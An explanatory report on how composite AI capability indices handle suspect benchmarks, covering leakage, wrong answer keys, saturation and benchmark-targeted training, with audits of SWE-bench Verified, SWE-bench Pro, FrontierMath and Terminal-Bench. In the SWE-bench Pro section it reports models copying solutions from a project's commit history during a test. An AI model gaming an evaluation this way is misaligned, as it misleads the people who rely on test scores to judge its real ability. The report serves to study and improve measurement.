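# Removing or Down-Weighting Suspect Benchmarks in Composite AI Capability Indices

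## What is a composite capability index, and when is one of its benchmarks suspect?

A composite capability index is a single score that combines an AI model's results on several tests. Two prominent examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests and compares AI models. People use these indices to rank models and to estimate the speed of AI progress from how fast the best score rises over time.

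Some of the benchmarks in a composite index have faults. Answers leak into models' training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and the strongest models come to answer nearly every question correctly. The index's maintainers have to decide what to do with a faulty benchmark, and their choice can change both the ranking of models and the estimated speed of progress.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Benchmarks are treated as measuring instruments, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that researchers often design them without formally checking their validity or reliability.

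A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Models below that range all fail, and nearly all models above it pass. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years. Its data on three maths benchmarks, from an early edition of the ECI, show why. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American school competition, and FrontierMath contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI. A dash marks a missing score.

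| Model | Release | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K left little room to show progress after March 2023, while FrontierMath showed almost no progress until late 2024. A composite index joins the ranges of capability that such benchmarks measure into one longer scale, and there are two main ways to do this.

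### Weights set by hand, and weights from a statistical model

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average. According to version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, dated November 2026, the index covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each evaluation carries between 5% and 15% of the total weight. The company tests all models under the same conditions, so anyone can trace what a benchmark contributes. A gain of ten points on an evaluation with a 10% weight adds one point to the index.

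The weights reflect a changing judgement about what matters. In January 2026 the company gave a quarter of the index to "agents", meaning tasks in which a model takes many steps using software tools. In June it raised that share to 34%, and in October it renamed the category and went back to weighting all four categories equally. The evaluations change too, so a score applies only to the version of the index that produced it.

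Epoch AI builds its index differently because few models have taken all the tests. It draws on its own test runs, independent leaderboards and figures that developers publish about their own models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind the ECI with a dataset of 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings. A plain average of such incomplete data would favour models that had taken mostly easy tests.

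The remedy comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical model that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the scores alone. Ho and colleagues compare it to chess, where both puzzles and players can have ratings. In an IRT index, a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and its slope is how sharply the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range much better,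 but gives little information about models far outside it.

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. A benchmark has more influence on the index the more its scores help to tell models apart, and nobody at Epoch AI sets the weights. Bridging benchmarks, on which both older and newer models have been tested, are especially important because their overlap keeps the scale consistent. OTIS Mock AIME is one example, with scores for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scale's units are fixed by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

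Either method assumes that one number can stand for many abilities. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true and adopt it for simplicity. The assumption works as well as it does because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations for this pattern: companies may improve each domain separately before every release, or there may be a general factor comparable to IQ. The pattern also helps in finding faults. When a model does far better on one benchmark than its other results predict, the gap needs an explanation, which may lie in the benchmark or the model.

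### The frontier growth rate

The frontier at any date is the best index score that any released model has achieved. The frontier growth rate is how much that score rises per year, which analysts estimate by fitting a line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. In Epoch AI's data, the line runs from o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026) and rises by 14 points a year. Models without the long step-by-step reasoning that o1 introduced improved by 6 points a year.

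Fourteen points has no meaning by itself because the anchors are arbitrary, so Epoch AI treats only changes in the slope as informative. Its best-known finding, from an earlier analysis, is an estimate that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A change in the slope will therefore look like a change in the pace of AI progress, whether the models or the tests caused it.

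### Four faults that people run together

A benchmark is suspect when its scores may no longer reflect the ability it was built to measure. Such a benchmark may be contaminated, broken or saturated. These faults have different causes and shift scores in different directions, although commentators often use the terms almost interchangeably.

Leakage, also called contamination, means that test questions, answers or solutions have reached a model's training data. For example, Artificial Analysis used problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination as an evaluation until January 2026. The contest is public, so the problems and worked solutions could have been in the training data of a model trained late in 2025, but not of one trained in 2024. It takes an audit to determine whether they were in a particular model's training data.

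Leakage raises scores most where the model would otherwise have failed. A model that can already solve 95% of the problems can gain at most five points from having seen them. The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose items the owner keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out material to 40%, with the stated aim of making the evaluations harder to game.

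A label flaw is a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a faulty test that misgrades a response. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, had a faulty test because its grader stopped programs after 60 seconds. Correct but slow code counted as a failure until the company extended the limit to 300 seconds. In the same release, the company corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long documents.

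Label flaws usually lower scores, and strong models lose the most. Suppose that 10 of 100 open questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model able to solve 30 will on average receive credit for 27, and a model able to solve 90 will receive credit for 81, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 54. A perfect model would score 90. Ho and colleagues note the same effect, a plateau below 100% caused by errors in the benchmark. But on a multiple-choice test a wrong key can reward a wrong guess, and a model that has memorised a leaked key gets credit for reproducing its mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings when it upgraded its graders in August 2026, which fits the usual direction. That release also moved one evaluation to a newer version, so the rise is only rough evidence of how much the old graders had lowered scores.

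A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis gave saturation as its reason for removing GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2026. A saturated benchmark no longer measures progress among the top models, even if its questions are sound and its answers are secret.

When a benchmark is saturated, the index understates further gains in capability. In a weighted average, if the leader scores 95% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, the next model can gain at most half a point on the index from that benchmark, however much better it is. In an IRT index, a saturated benchmark loses most of its influence over the leaders' scores, because strong models of very different capability would all score about the same on it. It can still help place older and weaker models.

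Label errors can make a benchmark saturate early. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. As the best models approach that score, a growing share of the questions they still "fail" are the faulty ones, and small differences between their scores reflect luck or memorised errors.

The remaining fault is training aimed at a benchmark whose questions have not leaked. A developer can collect or write thousands of problems in the style of a known test and train on those. This raises the model's score on that benchmark but improves its other abilities less, or not at all. Epoch AI uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for pursuing high scores while the model lags in the ability they are meant to measure. Held-out tests are only a partial defence, since a developer who knows the format can still practise for it. Artificial Analysis, for instance,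 keeps its AA-Briefcase tasks private but publishes a small example set.

This fault is the hardest to establish, because practice on similar problems is also how a model acquires a real skill. In the ECI data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small programming model from Alibaba, scored 35% on GSM8K with an ECI of about 85, while Meta's much larger Llama 2-13B scored 34% with an ECI of about 105. Heavy practice on school maths, leaked GSM8K questions or honest specialisation would each produce that result. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues found a milder case among large models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They took this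 as weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills, which would explain the results without a faulty benchmark.

### When a fault distorts the trend

A fault in a benchmark can make every score wrong without changing the measured growth rate. Suppose the true frontier stands at 130, 140 and 150 in three successive years, and leakage adds 4 points to each record. The records become 134, 144 and 154, and growth is still 10 points a year. If leakage instead adds nothing in the first year, 2 points in the second and 4 in the third, the records become 130, 142 and 154, and growth appears to be 12 points a year although the true rate is still 10.

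Leakage tends to grow with time. A benchmark cannot leak into a model that was finished before the benchmark was published, and copies of its questions, with discussions and solutions, accumulate afterwards. Targeted training probably grows too, since developers have more reason to train for a benchmark once it has become standard. Both would make progress look faster than it is. Label flaws and saturation also matter more over time, because they lower the scores of stronger models more, but they make recent progress look slower. The net error in a growth rate can therefore have either sign, and a list of faulty benchmarks is not enough to determine which.

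A fault that changes every model's benchmark score equally can still distort a fitted scale. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 55% corresponds to about one ECI point, and going from 90% to 95% to about three and a half. A leak that gave every model five extra percentage points would therefore raise the ECI scores of stronger models more, at least where that benchmark counted heavily in the estimate. The frontier line adds another bias because it includes only models that set a record, so a model with an inflated score is more likely to be on it than an equally able model without one. Models often set records by small margins. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, and the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide.

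An analyst can test how much a trend depends on one benchmark by recomputing the index without it, which is called a leave-one-benchmark-out test. Builders who suspect a benchmark can drop it from the calculation, down-weight it, repair it by correcting its items and rescoring the models, or retire it from a stated version onwards. Because the faults bias the index in known directions, choosing which ones to act on partly determines the result. Removing only leaked benchmarks tends to lower the estimate of recent growth, while correcting only answer keys tends to raise it. This is a reason to use an exclusion rule, a stated condition under which any benchmark is removed or given less weight, regardless of how that moves the index.

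## How strong is the evidence of leaked answers and wrong labels?

There is strong evidence that popular benchmarks contain leaked answers and faulty tests, but weaker evidence of how much these faults change a model's score, especially for leakage. Researchers have looked for the faults by prompting models to reproduce the reference answers, comparing scores on an old test set with scores on a newer one, and asking experts to re-examine the tasks and the grading.

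SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, has had the most scrutiny. Each of its 500 tasks starts from an "issue", a problem report filed on GitHub against one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and must write its own repair. It passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests that came with the original human repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

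The issues, the repairs and the tests are all public, and AI developers train their models on public code, so leakage is likely.

### Models that reproduce the reference solution

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested what models had seen. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. It could vary its questions and supply the first words of the reply. A separate model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Another model checked the strong cases for whether GPT-5 had given away the solution in its questions, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

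All three models reproduced some benchmark material. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed, the file name, and the exact wording of a programmer's comment. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a task from the web framework Django, produced the old and new versions of a rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

The third example is weaker evidence than OpenAI's description suggests. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a Django task about logins and, according to OpenAI, answered with the exact reference solution. The condition it added matches the reference solution word for word, including a password check that the fragment did not mention. But GPT-5.2 put the condition at the top of the function, before the code that looks for a username stored under another name, while the reference solution puts it after that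 code. As a result, GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins. The model had evidently seen the reference solution or a description of it, but did not reproduce it correctly.

OpenAI's probe shows that leakage reached all three models, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks drew a "strong" rating, so the published results could fit ten affected tasks or four hundred. The probe also does not show whether the models learned from copies of the benchmark or from the projects' own history on GitHub. This matters to anyone planning a replacement, because a model that has learned Django's history would have an advantage on any new benchmark that draws on that history.

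A model that reproduces a leaked answer might have solved the task anyway, so reproduction also does not show how many points the leak added. To measure the gain directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the leaked material, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial model.

OpenAI's report gives one clue to the size of the effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information supplied. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if leakage explains all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to the model's score through these tasks. Lucky guesses would make the true figure smaller, and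 leaked solutions to ordinary tasks, which nobody has counted, would make it larger. It is also debatable whether `edit_only` is a leak, since a human programmer who had read the Django 4.1 release notes would have known about it too. But that knowledge would not help repair unfamiliar software, which is the ability that users of the benchmark want to measure.

The most direct evidence of leakage comes from searching the training data, which outsiders can do only when a developer publishes it. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) describes one such search, in which Xin Zhou and co-authors compared software benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open model for writing code. They searched for duplicates automatically, and experts then checked the matches by hand. They found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the data,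 or about 53 tasks. That share does not carry over to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose training data is secret.

### Old test sets against fresh ones

If a model does much better on old issues than on comparable ones from after its training ended, leakage is a likely reason.

Prathifkumar and colleagues applied this idea to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models only to name the files that a repair would have to change, without showing them any code. In one version the models saw the issue and a list of the project's file paths, and in the other they saw only the issue. With so little information, the models should have done badly everywhere.

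The study used all 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also drew 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large collection of bug reports, taking 100 from each of five popular Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain, and replacing any that were too vague to act on. Finally, they used the January and September 2025 batches from SWE-rebench, which adds new issues continually. Both batches are from after November 2024, when the study says the models' training data ends. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5, rounded to whole numbers. Claude 3.7's scores were all within nine points of these.

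| Test set | Issues | Named every file (issue and file list) | Named every file (issue only) | Named at least one file (issue and file list) | Named at least one file (issue only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 65% | 84% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 21% | 12% | 69% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 43% | 17% | 87% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 28% | 12% | 74% | 34% |

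Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every relevant file more than five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that SWE-bench Verified was probably in the training data.

The fivefold gap exaggerates the evidence of leaked answers, though. A model gets credit on this measure only if it names every file in the repair, which is harder when a repair spans many files, and the study does not control for the number of files. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of issues and every correct file for 65%, so it seldom found only some of the files. On BeetleBox the figures were 43% and 12%. If most SWE-bench Verified repairs changed a single file, one would expect this pattern whether or not the model had seen them before.

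Counting the issues for which a model named at least one correct file has the opposite bias, because a repair that touches many files gives the model more chances to name one. When models see only the issue, they still score 30 to 39 points higher on SWE-bench Verified by this measure. This is the best evidence in the study, because the most obvious difference in difficulty should have lowered SWE-bench Verified's relative score.

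But the gap shrinks to 15 points or less once the models also have the file list, and they then score higher on the January batch of SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified (87% against 84%). This contradicts the paper's statement that results on SWE-bench Verified are always significantly better. The models' main disadvantage on the other test sets was not knowing the file names. They could have learned how Django arranges its files from years of public code and discussion, without memorising any repairs. Prathifkumar and colleagues reply that models would then know the layout of other popular projects too. That is a fair point, but some projects are more popular than others, and the study does not measure how much text about each one the models had seen.

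Given the file list, Claude 3.5 also performed differently on the two SWE-rebench batches, naming every file for 43% of the January issues and 28% of the September ones. If the November 2024 date is right, neither batch could have been in its training data. The September batch has only 50 issues, so chance may explain much of the difference, and difficulty may explain the rest. Two fresh test sets can differ by 15 points without leakage, so a similar gap between an old set and a fresh one is hard to interpret.

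Locating a file is also not the same as repairing it, so none of these figures can be converted into points on the benchmark. An earlier study by Reem Aleithan and co-authors, which Prathifkumar and colleagues also summarise, came closer to measuring the effect on scores. It found that 94% of the issues in the original SWE-bench predated the training cut-offs of common models. The researchers then built a new set from later issues, and models solved significantly fewer of them. A drop in solved issues is what matters to an index, but this drop also mixes the effects of leakage and difficulty.

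The software that surrounds the model is another source of error when comparing complete repairs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools, computing environments and token limits that Epoch AI uses to run the benchmark. Scores rose significantly. A researcher who compared an old score from one set-up with a new score from another could mistake the effect of such a change for leakage, or miss a real effect of leakage. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that so many choices affect a result that any two scores are hard to compare.

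A better design would take issues from the same projects from before and after a model's training cut-off, match them by the size of the fix, and test the model on them with the same tools. Even then, the newer issues might be harder, because a mature project may have few easy bugs left.

### Expert audits of the tasks

Audits give the firmest evidence of label flaws because an engineer can point to the line in a test that rejects a correct answer. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

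In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct repair need not have. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads a certain kind of annotation. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. The description of one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, mentions only one bug in a function for finding modular roots, but the original repair fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three. The remaining 7 have various other faults.

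The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The share of faulty tasks among those 362 is probably lower than the 59.4% found in the audit, because o3 solved them consistently, which would be unlikely if their tests rejected correct answers. But leakage can hide such flaws, because a model that learned the required names in training would pass the task every time and so keep it out of the audit.

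The unaudited tasks probably also include those whose tests are too lenient, because models pass such tests easily. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines repairs that the automatic grader had passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review them. The review covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 tasks, and the maintainers judged many of the repairs not good enough to accept. A maintainer may refuse a working repair for reasons of style or quality, so these refusals are not a count of wrong labels. In a narrower check, which Prathifkumar and colleagues attribute to You Wang and co-authors, performance fell by 4.5% when all of a project's tests were run, not only those that the original repair had modified.

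Earlier estimates of the error rate were much lower. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark gives its previous estimate as 5–10%, and an Epoch AI analysis called the rate "relatively low". That would be 25 to 50 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty tasks in little more than a quarter of the set. Three experts had looked at each of those 82 tasks in the 2024 review, which passed them all as sound. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew which tasks a strong model kept failing and could read its failed attempts. Estimates based only on experts reading the tasks are therefore likely to be too low.

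If the 82 faulty tasks were truly impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, or 418 of the 500 tasks. A model that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 faulty tasks, which would suggest that it knew what the hidden tests required, most likely through leakage. When OpenAI published its audit, the best reported score was 80.9%, just under the limit. A model might still exceed the limit without leakage, because OpenAI says only that the faults made the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model may guess a function name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

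The two faults can also offset each other. Suppose a model solves 400 tasks, for a score of 80%, and 31 of those tasks are faulty, as many of the near-impossible ones as GPT-5.2 solved. It has then solved 369 of the 418 tasks without known faults, or 88%. Its overall score is lower than that, even though memorised answers may have contributed to both scores.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's February report recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, partly because the same questioning procedure had found fewer and milder signs of leakage in it. No model had reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of label flaws.

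OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public part. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the second found 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

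The faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test required two. Other faults help the model, such as "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete repair pass. Engineers chose this type most often, for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, while the agents' route gave 4.1%. The two routes agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. An audit of this kind is accurate enough to establish that a benchmark has a serious problem, but the share of tasks it counts as faulty depends on the reviewers.

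The best models had scored above the ceiling that the faults would seem to set, reaching 80.3% on these tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If low-coverage tests let models pass and every other fault blocked them, the highest possible score would be about 77% on the agents' count or 75% on the engineers'. The best models would then have passed some 25 to 35 tasks that they should have failed. Some of the faults may be less serious than the word "broken" implies, or the models may have had help. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying the solution from a project's commit history (its record of past changes), which was available to them during the test. A search of training data would not find that kind of leak. Epoch AI guards against it on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the history after the date of each issue and cutting off network access.

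SWE-bench Pro also shows that leakage and unsound tests need separate evidence. OpenAI's February evidence addressed leakage but did not show whether the tests were sound.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath's mathematics problems with OpenAI's support and kept most of them unpublished, which protects them against leakage. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The benchmark has more label flaws than either of the software tests.

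On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI published a second version a month later, after human review, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the first covers only fatal errors.

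The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the breakdown, from which the shares follow.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

In Tiers 1–3 the reviewers could repair nearly all the faulty problems, but in Tier 4 they removed more than a third of them. If every error had blocked a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. If the errors also fell evenly on easy and hard problems, GPT-5's 27% in the early edition of the ECI would correspond to about 47% on sound problems. This is an extreme case, because an error in a problem's wording need not change its answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of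 Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores did go up when the organisation rescored the models, while rankings stayed broadly similar.

Secrecy may have helped these errors survive, because it also prevents outsiders from noticing wrong answers. Users of Terminal-Bench, a public test in which models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, reported many of the faults that its maintainers later corrected.

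OpenAI remarks that stronger models now let auditors inspect tests and solutions in a depth that was previously impractical. A jump in the measured error rate may therefore come from a more thorough search rather than a worse benchmark, and older benchmarks with low estimated error rates may have been checked less thoroughly. A model can flag a wrong answer in the key when its own answer differs, but it will miss the error if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

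### What repairs reveal about scores

Rerunning the same models on corrected tasks shows how much the faults matter, which a count of faulty tasks cannot. The clearest figures come from Terminal-Bench. Buchanan, Linderman and Re (*Benchmarks as Software*) checked version 2.0 with automatic tests and a language model acting as judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). They released the corrected tasks as version 2.1 and compared 19 agents (combinations of a model and the software that runs it) on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points.

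Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that in one of the 28 tasks, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query while the tests required Spark SQL, a different query language. Other failures came from outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, or from too little computing power. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and in version 2.1 none remains unsolved. At least some of the previously unsolved tasks were therefore broken, although they had looked like the hardest tasks in the benchmark and the ones that would separate future models from present ones.

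The agents' ranking hardly moved: Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, where 1 means an identical order. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed benchmarks falsely promote weak models and penalise better ones. This result and the FrontierMath result count against the strongest version of that warning. Particular models can still be misranked, and a change of one or two places at the top matters to a company that advertises its rank. Across the whole field, though, these two repairs changed scores much more than rankings. A stable ranking does not settle whether newer models gained more from the repair than older ones, which is what matters for a growth rate.

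Some benchmark faults have almost no effect on scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines. It calculates that removing them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Leaving them out could change a score by as much as 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and none of those 16, but at least one run had solved 11 of them.

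No comparable before-and-after measurement exists for leakage in SWE-bench Verified, because a builder can correct a test and run it again but cannot remove a solution from a finished model's training. The evidence for label flaws now includes measured changes in scores as well as counts. The evidence for leakage is still limited to examples and gaps between test sets, and those gaps could have other explanations.

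### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

Epoch AI has begun to publish verdicts on other people's benchmarks as well as its own. Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 in the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, as an effort to audit benchmarks and provide a consistent source of information on their quality. Each review rates a benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information for a verdict.

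SWE-bench Verified is rated "Flawed", but the page that displays the rating still gives the earlier error estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI's audit found a rate of at least 16.4%. The earlier estimate alone would make the benchmark seem fairly sound, and the rating doesn't show how many tasks are in doubt.

The rating also doesn't indicate which way the scores are wrong. Whether to act on the rating is a separate decision. To act on it, an index builder would need to know the type of fault, the share of tasks it affects, and how correcting it changes the scores of older and newer models. Audits of SWE-bench Verified have identified the type of fault and set a lower limit on the share of tasks affected, but the best available evidence on how scores change comes from other benchmarks.

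## What have index builders done with suspect benchmarks?

Index builders have mostly removed benchmarks because they had become too easy for the best models. They have seldom cited leaked answers or faulty tests as the reason, and they have tended to repair faulty tests instead of dropping them. The best record of these decisions is Artificial Analysis's changelog for its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI instead keeps old benchmarks in the ECI and uses a statistical model to determine how much each one counts.

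### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, had earlier cited all three faults when it replaced all six benchmarks in its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. The leaderboard had ranked models by their average score on six public benchmarks, which were ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K.

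It gave three reasons when it announced the change. The best models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests had become saturated. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because developers had fine-tuned them on data sets containing those questions. Finally, some benchmarks had errors. Researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU, and the set-up for GSM8K cut off a model's response at a colon, which penalised models that explained their working.

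Hugging Face replaced the whole set at once, so its decision does not show whether leakage or errors alone would have been enough to remove a benchmark. The replacements were harder tests, including MMLU-Pro (a revised MMLU with ten answer options), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. MMLU-Pro stayed in the Artificial Analysis index until January 2026, and GPQA's Diamond subset until September 2026.

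### Removals from the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis launched its index in January 2024, and its changelog lists individual removals starting in August 2025. That month, the company replaced the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics contest with the 2025 edition and removed MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems. Using the latest edition of a contest limits leakage, but the company did not give this as its reason, and it removed AIME 2025 five months later.

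The table lists every evaluation that Artificial Analysis removed or replaced from version 4.0 to version 5.0.1, with the reason it gave.

| Version | Removed or replaced | Stated reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | None in the changelog; press reports cite saturation | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt joined the index |
| 4.1 (16 June 2026) | IFBench | Saturation | None named |
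| 4.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Harder, more robust tasks that better separate leading models | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 4.1 | τ²-Bench Telecom | Same as for Terminal-Bench Hard | τ³-Banking |
| 4.1.1 (6 August 2026) | Nothing | – | – |
| 4.2 (4 September 2026) | GPQA Diamond | Saturation | None named; AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf joined the index |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Harder tasks, with better instructions and checks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
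| 4.3 | τ³-Banking | Broader range of work and a private test set | AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | None in the changelog | HLE-Diamond |
| 5.0 | CritPt | None in the changelog | CritPt v2, hard subset |
| 5.0 | SciCode | None in the changelog | None named; FrontierCode 2.0 joined the same category |
| 5.0 | GDPval-AA, AA-LCR | None in the changelog | None named |
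| 5.0.1 (November 2026) | Nothing | – | – |

The three removals in version 4.0 show how hard it can be to tell one fault from another. VentureBeat reported that leading models had become too capable for traditional tests to distinguish between them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also presented saturation as the background to the change. But leakage was also a plausible reason to remove AIME 2025, since its problems had been public for most of a year.

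Leakage can cause saturation by pushing scores towards the ceiling, so a benchmark can have both problems. Index builders can cite saturation from the scores alone, but to cite leakage they would need an audit, and they would in effect be accusing the developers of the top-ranked models in their own index. The reasons they give for removing or down-weighting benchmarks therefore probably understate the role of leakage.

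Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a clearer explanation for removing IFBench in June, announcing that the benchmark, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". The company continued to run IFBench on new models and publish the results, as it later did with GDPval-AA, a test of office work from 44 occupations. By contrast, it stopped reporting results for MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MATH-500 altogether. An outsider can therefore check the effect of removing IFBench by putting it back into the index and recalculating recent models' scores, but cannot do so for a benchmark that nobody has run on those models.

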